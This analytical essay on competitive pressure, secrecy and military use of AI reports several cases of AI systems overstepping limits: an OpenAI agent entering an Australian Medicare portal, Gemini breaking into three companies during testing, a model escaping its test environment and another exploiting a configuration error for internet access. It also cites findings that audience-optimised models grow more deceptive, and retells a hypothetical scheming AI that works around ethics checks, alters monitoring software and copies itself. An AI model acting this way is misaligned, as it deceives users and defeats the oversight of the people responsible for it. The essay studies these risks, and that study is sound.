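El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for an audience can make a language model less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every text. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty people with different personalities, who commented on both versions and picked one. El and Zou then trained each writing model on the versions the majority preferred. In a variant they called *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

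The study compared the trained models with the untrained ones on new items, where a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. A third model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for falsehoods and other harms. These are some of the results for text feedback.

| Model and task | Contests won after training | Harm | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
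| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Across both training methods and all the harms they measured, the rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no such material. Human judges also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's, in 520 of 925 cases. (The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but those figures come from different training methods.)

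The experiment shows how a company's incentives could affect its AI's behaviour. A developer that trained a model to win sales could end up with one that misleads customers, although nobody asked for that. But the increases are mostly small in absolute terms, and Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate while winning almost no extra customers, so some of the dishonesty may come from the training itself rather than from what wins sales. The simulated customers also saw only the pitch, so they could not buy the watch case, find that it was not silicone and return it.

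In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played in pairs, each taking the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money. A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. That risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

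The data supported neither of the main predictions that the two researchers had registered in advance. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90% played Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60%, and a participant's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people copied their opponents. In the fullest statistical analysis, players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Race position had a weaker effect. When both players had last chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant and disappeared when the analysis left out first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe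 against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. This evidence is weaker than the study's title implies.

The copying fits the claim in *Against racing to AGI* that racing provokes more racing. But the experiment cannot show that competition itself makes people act less safely, because it had no comparison group without rivals. Unsafe play also earned more in each round whatever the opponent did, so some participants may have chosen it for the higher pay. The game probably understates the problem in one respect, since a reckless player endangered only their own winnings, while an AI company can put other people at risk.

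### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, a pledge meant to resist this kind of pressure. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model's prediction that when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

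From August, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. On 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Later that month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

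OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that the company resumed training on 1 October, after strengthening its security and blocking internet access.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. Amodei said it would postpone *pre-training* for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security, and more than a hundred other employees were following them. Amodei said Anthropic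 would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He also acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the lost time.

These decisions count against the claim that competition always overrides safety, though Anthropic's delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI's pauses followed failures in its own systems, and a company has selfish reasons to stop when its models break out of the environments it built for them. Amodei said that no incident had caused Anthropic's delay, and he announced it only eleven days after the company had raised $81.3 billion by listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange. A company that always gave in to pressure from investors would probably not have slowed down then. Still, a leading company can probably tolerate a six-week delay, and the public has to rely mainly on Anthropic's own account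 of what it stopped.

Employees at the companies also argued for a slower pace, in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that by late November many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed it was no longer safe to release the companies' most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. So Arbital's point that a company's staff can refuse still applied, at least to the extent that managers had to take account of them.

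### From promises to rules

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) names competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. The government responded with a voluntary accord, which Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, speaking at the launch, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

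According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed the accord agreed on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. These deadlines make it easier for outsiders to check whether a company has kept its promises. But a voluntary accord does little about the basic problem, because a company that falls behind its competitors can abandon it, much as Anthropic abandoned its pledge.

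Amodei reached a similar conclusion in November, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He proposed compulsory risk assessments, audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. A company caught in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe would want this kind of rule, because it could then be careful without losing ground to a rival.

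David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that small companies cannot. He may be right about audits, though a rule that protects large companies from competition can also reduce racing. His objection applies less well to the compulsory wait, which would mainly slow the companies that build one frontier model after another. Ya Libnan reported that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

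### Capitalism or competition

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame capitalism for weakening AI safety. They claim that today's economy pursues growth at the expense of human wellbeing and the environment. They argue that AI developed in such an economy is unlikely to serve wellbeing or the environment either, and that people would in effect be training it "to pursue exponential growth as a goal". They think an economy that aimed at enough for everyone within environmental limits would produce much less dangerous AI.

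Their remedies come from *post-growth economics*, which rejects rising national output as a goal for wealthy countries. They would cap resource use and replace maximising with *satisficing*, or stopping at what is good enough. They would also treat AI as common property and favour tools that support people's autonomy over agents that act on their own.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the economy's goal to the AI's goal. A company that wants to grow does not have to give its model a desire for growth. El and Zou provide some of the closest evidence for a link, but they found a modest increase in dishonesty, in models that had learned to please an audience. The link also did not depend on money, since disinformation rose by between 22% and 27% in all four versions of the election task, where the models were competing for votes.

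Money plays no part in the race model either. Its teams want to finish first, and they could be ministries as easily as companies. In October 1960, for example, the Soviet Union was hurrying, without any profit motive, to test a new long-range missile, the R-16, before the anniversary of the revolution. Crews were repairing the fuelled rocket on its launch pad when an engine ignited, and the explosion killed dozens of people. The authorities said that the commander, Marshal Nedelin, had died in a plane crash, and they hid the disaster for decades.

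O'Neill and colleagues could fairly answer that they are criticising growth rather than private ownership, and that Soviet planners wanted growth too. But the R-16 was part of a contest for military advantage, and a country that had given up growth could still fear its neighbours. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid lagging behind a rival state. Countries can therefore race without capitalism, though it may still explain much of the current race, in which private investors fund several companies to build nearly the same thing at once. Public ownership could reduce the number of competitors within a country, but it would not reduce the number of countries competing.

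Defenders of markets object, with some reason, that customers and courts reward safety. An agent that ignores its owner's limits is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Airlines, one of Gyges's examples, compete for profit, and their planes seldom crash. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, compared AI with airlines when he told Huamani and Chan, "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures."

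Airline passengers have good reason to punish an unsafe airline, because their own lives are at risk and a crash is hard to miss. Customers have much less reason to punish an AI company for a risk that falls on strangers, or for a falsehood they never discover. Liability covers some of what customers overlook, if the victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay. But a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would bankrupt any company before it had compensated the victims, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue. For harms on that scale, a penalty can change a developer's behaviour only if it applies before the disaster, when the company decides whether to train or release the system.

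## How secrecy hides both kinds of failure

A rule that applies before a disaster works only if someone outside the company knows the dangerous system exists. Secrecy can hide an AI system pursuing misaligned goals. It can also hide a company cutting its tests, or a government agency misusing a system that works properly.

### Four kinds of secrecy

AI companies keep *trade secrets* from their rivals, including their training methods, their data and their models' *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Suppose a developer announces that its new model almost never deceives users in tests. If the training data is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it included those same tests, which would make the result weak evidence of honesty. This secrecy mainly increases the danger from misaligned goals, because it can keep independent researchers from finding a fault that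 the developer has missed.

*Internal deployment* means using an AI system inside the company that developed it, before or without releasing it. If the company does not report this, outsiders cannot check how capable the system is, what safeguards it has or which of the company's computers it controls. This makes both dangers worse, because nobody outside the company can see a system escaping its developer's control or a developer using a system to gain power.

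Companies also restrict what their staff may say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the demand after the report. Such agreements stop outsiders from checking whether engineers warned against a release and managers overruled them. They mostly increase the danger from institutions, because they protect managers' decisions from scrutiny. They also weaken one of Arbital's reasons for thinking companies less dangerous than machines, which is that a frightened employee can talk to a journalist.

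Governments classify information about their own use of AI, so outsiders, often including most legislators, cannot check how often a military system makes mistakes or whom an intelligence agency is using AI to watch. This too increases the institutional danger most, though classification can also hide a technical failure, as Soviet secrecy did after the R-16 explosion.

### A lead that nobody outside can see

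Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, has made the most detailed argument about internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) first explains why a company might keep its best system to itself. Selling access to a model lets competitors use it too. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so if the model can do their work, the company may gain more by using it to build the next model than by selling access.

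In 2025, there was limited evidence that companies were already holding systems back. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

Stix and colleagues then estimate how fast a hidden lead could grow. They assume that better algorithms normally make training three times as efficient each year, so the same performance needs a third of the computing power a year later. If AI systems doing the research raised this to nine times a year, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months, because two threefold improvements multiply to nine. (They call this a tripling of the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would improve efficiency 27-fold in a year.) Each new system could replace the previous one as researcher,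 and progress might keep accelerating. Because the gains would come from software, the company might not need to build a data centre or order chips, either of which would alert outsiders.

Such a lead could end in loss of control. In one of the report's examples, a company tells an AI system to improve the company's AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it more computing power and freedom. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow its work, and it learns that it succeeds more often when it quietly works around them. It is now *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned. By the time anyone noticed, it might have altered the monitoring software, made hidden copies of itself and influenced the training of its successors.

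The same lead could be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. A company with millions of AI workers might out-compete businesses staffed by people in almost any industry, and its workforce would never strike. Regulators would struggle to investigate the AI workers' decisions because they would be made so quickly. A few executives with sole access to the system could eventually use it against an elected government.

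Both outcomes require a large lead that outsiders don't notice. A lead may not grow large enough, because new ideas in AI usually need testing on expensive hardware, and faster researchers might spend longer waiting for their experiments. Rivals could also catch up before the lead gave its owner much power.

The public knows from staff objections at OpenAI and Anthropic that both companies have powerful unreleased models. Holding back a release for safety also lengthens the time in which only the developer has the system. The compulsory wait that Amodei proposed would deal with this problem because it applies to internal use, unlike a rule that covered only public releases.

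### Two delayed disclosures

An internal system may have weaker safeguards than a public one. Researchers sometimes use *helpful-only* models, for example, which never refuse a request. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website in June 2026 also lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme). The article reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

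| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending entered a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of past agent runs. | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mailed a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. | Still only OpenAI, because nobody at the agency noticed the e-mail |
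| 11 September | The agency found the e-mail in its daily check. | The agency's security staff |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline. | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
| 17 September | The agency briefed advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher. | The minister |
| 19 September | Gallagher's staff told other ministers' offices. | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
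| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. | The public |

The harm was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and what it did see included aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese complained about the delay and the choice of a public inbox, ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. OpenAI said it had spent the time between August and September "validating and investigating the facts". It apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also told an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

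OpenAI took weeks to discover the breach, which suggests poor monitoring rather than concealment. The four weeks it then took to warn the agency are harder to excuse, since it could have done so while still investigating. The government took another two weeks to tell the public. On 18 September the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". The portal had already been offline for three days, so secrecy was no longer needed to stop attackers from using the flaw, though the agency still had logs to check.

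Google's case began in May, when its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test run by Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models. Irregular told Google in late July, after the news that OpenAI agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities but not the public. It confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the only AI laboratories not to disclose such an incident. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that the other three had already disclosed breaches from the same series of tests.

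Google said the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. According to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. But companies that offer bug bounties have invited people to look. Google also declined to say which version of Gemini was involved. If the model did stop by itself, that is mildly reassuring evidence about its goals, and Google's silence kept that evidence from outside researchers too.

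Cook claims that AI companies wanted to hide their trouble controlling AI, until whistleblowers and others exposed it. Google's conduct fits this claim fairly well. OpenAI's fits less well, because the company found the Medicare breach in its own review and reported it, though late and clumsily. But in both cases, the developer decided when outsiders would learn that its AI had entered their systems.

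### What the law makes companies reveal

Most AI rules apply when a company releases a system to the public. As a result, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies have to disclose very little about what they develop and use internally. Stix and colleagues (2025) were somewhat more hopeful, finding that most of the more than 20 passed or proposed US and EU legal texts they examined used the word "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use. But until a court or regulator rules otherwise, a company's lawyers can argue that the word excludes internal use.

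California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the reporting rule mainly covers injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The public will see only anonymised totals of the incident reports.

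New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

Whistleblower laws help when reporting rules fail, because employees may know about a danger that their company has not reported. SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic risk, but only if their job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers the same danger has to rely on more general laws. An Illinois law, for example, protects any employee who in good faith tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

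Outside audits could test what companies report. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit. A voluntary EU code asks developers to use independent evaluators, with exceptions. Under the White House accord, companies are to use internal controls to track what their AI can do, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An external auditor with full access could discover a hidden lead, but the accord does not legally require any company to grant that access.

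These checks are weakest where governments are involved. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk and lets companies remove details from published documents to protect national security. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. No state whistleblower law can permit an employee to reveal federal secrets.

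### The Super Intelligence Force

Cook's complaint that no agency investigates AI failures may become partly outdated. On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Cybernews' *Clayton put in charge of super intelligence task force* reports that the force's other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office.

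The Force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also review how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the Force had adopted its charter. A day later, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force had told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". If the 120 days began in mid-October, the Force's report is due in mid-February 2027.

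The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's and coordinate cases against criminals, fraudsters and foreign states that misuse AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* adds that one of the task force's leaders wants to strengthen routine reporting of AI risks and press companies to maintain internal safeguards.

Clayton's group could therefore reduce secrecy between companies and the government, but it is less likely to do so between the government and the public, because an intelligence chief leads the group and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its charter calls for improvements under existing legal powers, so a general duty to report would still need a new law. The group also aims to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

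### When secrecy makes AI safer

Some secrecy prevents harm. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without its developer's safeguards, and Stix and colleagues name foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves. Publishing instructions for making a pathogen, or details of an unpatched security flaw, would help anyone who wanted to use them. Secrecy can also slow a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities take more care than teams that know everyone's.

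The risk of theft justifies hiding the weights and the technical details that would let someone rebuild the model, but not the test results, because nobody can copy a model from its scores. The danger of spreading harmful knowledge justifies some government classification, as well as silence about a flaw until someone repairs it. That would have justified silence about the Medicare portal until 15 September. It does not explain why Google was still silent that month, since Irregular said it had fixed the problems on its side weeks earlier.

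The race model offers the best reason to conceal a powerful internal system. But a company that has tested its system knows its own capability, and in the version of the model where companies have this knowledge, secrecy sometimes makes a disaster more likely. None of these arguments justifies stopping employees from warning a regulator who can keep technical secrets.

Confidential reporting would preserve most of the benefits of secrecy. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies give selected government agencies information about a system's capabilities, tests and safeguards before using it internally. Their models are industries that handle dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, where regulators receive safety-critical information that the public may not see. A regulator could then know about a dangerous lead without revealing it to rivals or thieves. Such reporting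 would protect better against misaligned AI than against the state, because officials who want the advantage of a secret system have little reason to expose it.

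## Military use and rivalry between states

Armed forces have stronger reasons than companies to adopt AI early, because falling behind a rival may lose them a war. They have already used it in operations where mistakes killed people or nearly did. The known cases are mostly relevant to the institutional view, because none shows any sign of an AI system pursuing a goal of its own.

### How approval becomes a formality

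Officers call the steps from finding a target to hitting it the *kill chain*. Software gathers data, such as satellite photographs, intercepted calls and old intelligence files, and recommends a target. A person approves or rejects the recommendation, and if it is approved, a crew fires. A warning system works similarly, but the software recommends an alarm and the action may be retaliation.

Human approval is the main safeguard, but it takes time. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets in a day and 50 of them are wrong. Ten officers working eight hours each would have less than five minutes per target, which is enough to read the software's summary but not to order a new photograph. An officer who approved everything would be right 95% of the time and so would learn to trust the software. Rereading the summary would not reveal an error copied from an old file.

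### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, describes the causes in detail. Its main sources are anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry.

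The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Planners entered the site into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders choose targets and run operations. The site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials described several missed chances to prevent this.

| When | What might have revealed the mistake | Why it did not |
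|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Satellite images showed new walls and entrances separating the school from the base. | The military's records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. |
| 2019 | An analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them. | The analyst's notes went into a system with no connection to the main database for targeting. |
| Before the war | US Central Command, which carried out the attack, had ten specialists in reducing civilian harm. | Cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth left one, and planners did not involve the group. |
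| Late February 2026 | Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets. | Maven reduced much of that work to minutes, and some staff expected it to flag outdated information. |

The government had ordered an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. According to the officials, the order left less time to choose targets.

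Bloomberg puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's figure of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), by Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, gives a figure of 168.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab school strike. It first blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In June President Trump said "Mistakes are made", as Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* recalls, but in July he doubted that anyone would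 ever be able to say what had happened.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. The Pentagon's inquiry had been nearly complete for months by then, but officials planned to withhold its report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to release it.

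How much AI contributed is also in dispute. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault. The officials' account supports the company on the data, because the record was wrong before anyone entered it into Maven. Armies also make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps, and three people died. In Minab, Maven sped up the process, and some of its users wrongly believed the software was checking the intelligence for them.

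Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, blamed people. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he thinks a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could already barely find people to do it. It is unclear whether the civilian-harm specialists would have spotted the school. But Hegseth's cuts and the demand for speed were human decisions, and perfect intent alignment in Maven would not have reversed them.

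### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to CNN's sources, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, a special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated as ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered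 how the analyst had produced it.

The second use of AI made the first mistake harder to notice. People are somewhat wary of a chatbot's answer on a screen, but the same answer in an official format looks as though a trained analyst has already checked it. Unlike in Minab, a late human check stopped this operation.

One source said the report "almost started a war", but China might not have fought over a boarding. Johnstone says the aircraft were on their way to attack, whereas the sources described a plan to board the ship. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

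According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, CNN concluded that people acting on false information from AI are a more immediate danger than AI "going out of control". That is a fair reading of the incident, but the more immediate danger may not be the larger one.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known account of approval becoming a formality comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. The army began relying on Lavender's lists after it checked a sample by hand and found them right about 90% of the time.

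One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Two of Abraham's sources said the army had also allowed strikes that it expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

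The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to examine every target independently. Abraham's account depends on anonymous officers, though there were several and they had used the system themselves.

If those officers are right, the Gaza case supports the institutional view more strongly than Minab does, because commanders knew roughly how often the software was wrong and accepted that rate, while nobody in Minab seems to have known that the target was a school. More accurate software would have spared some of the people it marked by mistake, but commanders also decided how many bystanders could die.

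### The case for military AI

Defenders of military AI argue that it can make attacks more precise. The Minab strike offers some support, because the 2019 note about the site was in a system that the targeting database could not reach. Software that linked the two systems might have caught the contradiction. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but one anonymous remark without figures is weak evidence.

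There is better evidence that AI speeds up targeting. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied an American army corps that had used Maven in exercises. The corps said that with Maven, about 20 people could match the pace of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had needed more than 2,000. This shows a large saving in labour, but not better targets. An army can use the saved time to check each target more carefully or to hit more targets, and in Iran the order for an overwhelming attack favoured hitting more.

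Letting machines act quickly is easiest to justify against incoming missiles, because air-defence crews have only seconds to react and no time for lengthy review. But American Patriot batteries, which could identify and engage threats largely automatically, shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen. An error by a defensive system usually does less harm than an error in a list of bombing targets, because it puts fewer people at risk.

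Deterrence is harder to test, since nobody can observe a war that did not happen. The argument is that a rival will not attack if it expects to lose, so it has to be able to see its opponent's strength. It can count missiles and ships by satellite, but it would struggle to judge an AI system's abilities, which even the system's developers measure poorly.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that such promises distract from a subtler danger, which is that AI in sensors, intelligence and communications could give leaders false confidence in the information behind their decisions. The officers who sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship were in that position, because people made every decision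 but had the wrong facts.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced its intentions, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

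In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. About three-quarters escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, the kind that destroys cities, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply as a deadline approached, which is worrying because real crises often have deadlines.

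These percentages do not predict how a real crisis would end. There were only 21 games, and developers have since released newer models. No group of people played the same game for comparison, so the results cannot show that the models are more warlike than human leaders. No lives were at stake when a model chose a nuclear strike, and the rules sometimes made an action more severe than the model had intended. The results also reveal little about misaligned goals, because the models were trying to win, as instructed.

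No state has announced a plan to let a language model command its forces, so the experiment is more relevant to models that give advice. A president who asked one of these models for options might get far more ways to escalate than to back down.

### Whether a company can refuse a state

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit what a state could do with its AI. The company was willing to do military work, and *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) cites reports that American forces used its Claude models in operations in Venezuela and Iran. But Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

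In January Hegseth told the Pentagon to become "AI-first", according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic kept its two limits on how its models could be used, the Pentagon cancelled the company's contract and turned to OpenAI. Officials had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president wide powers over private industry.

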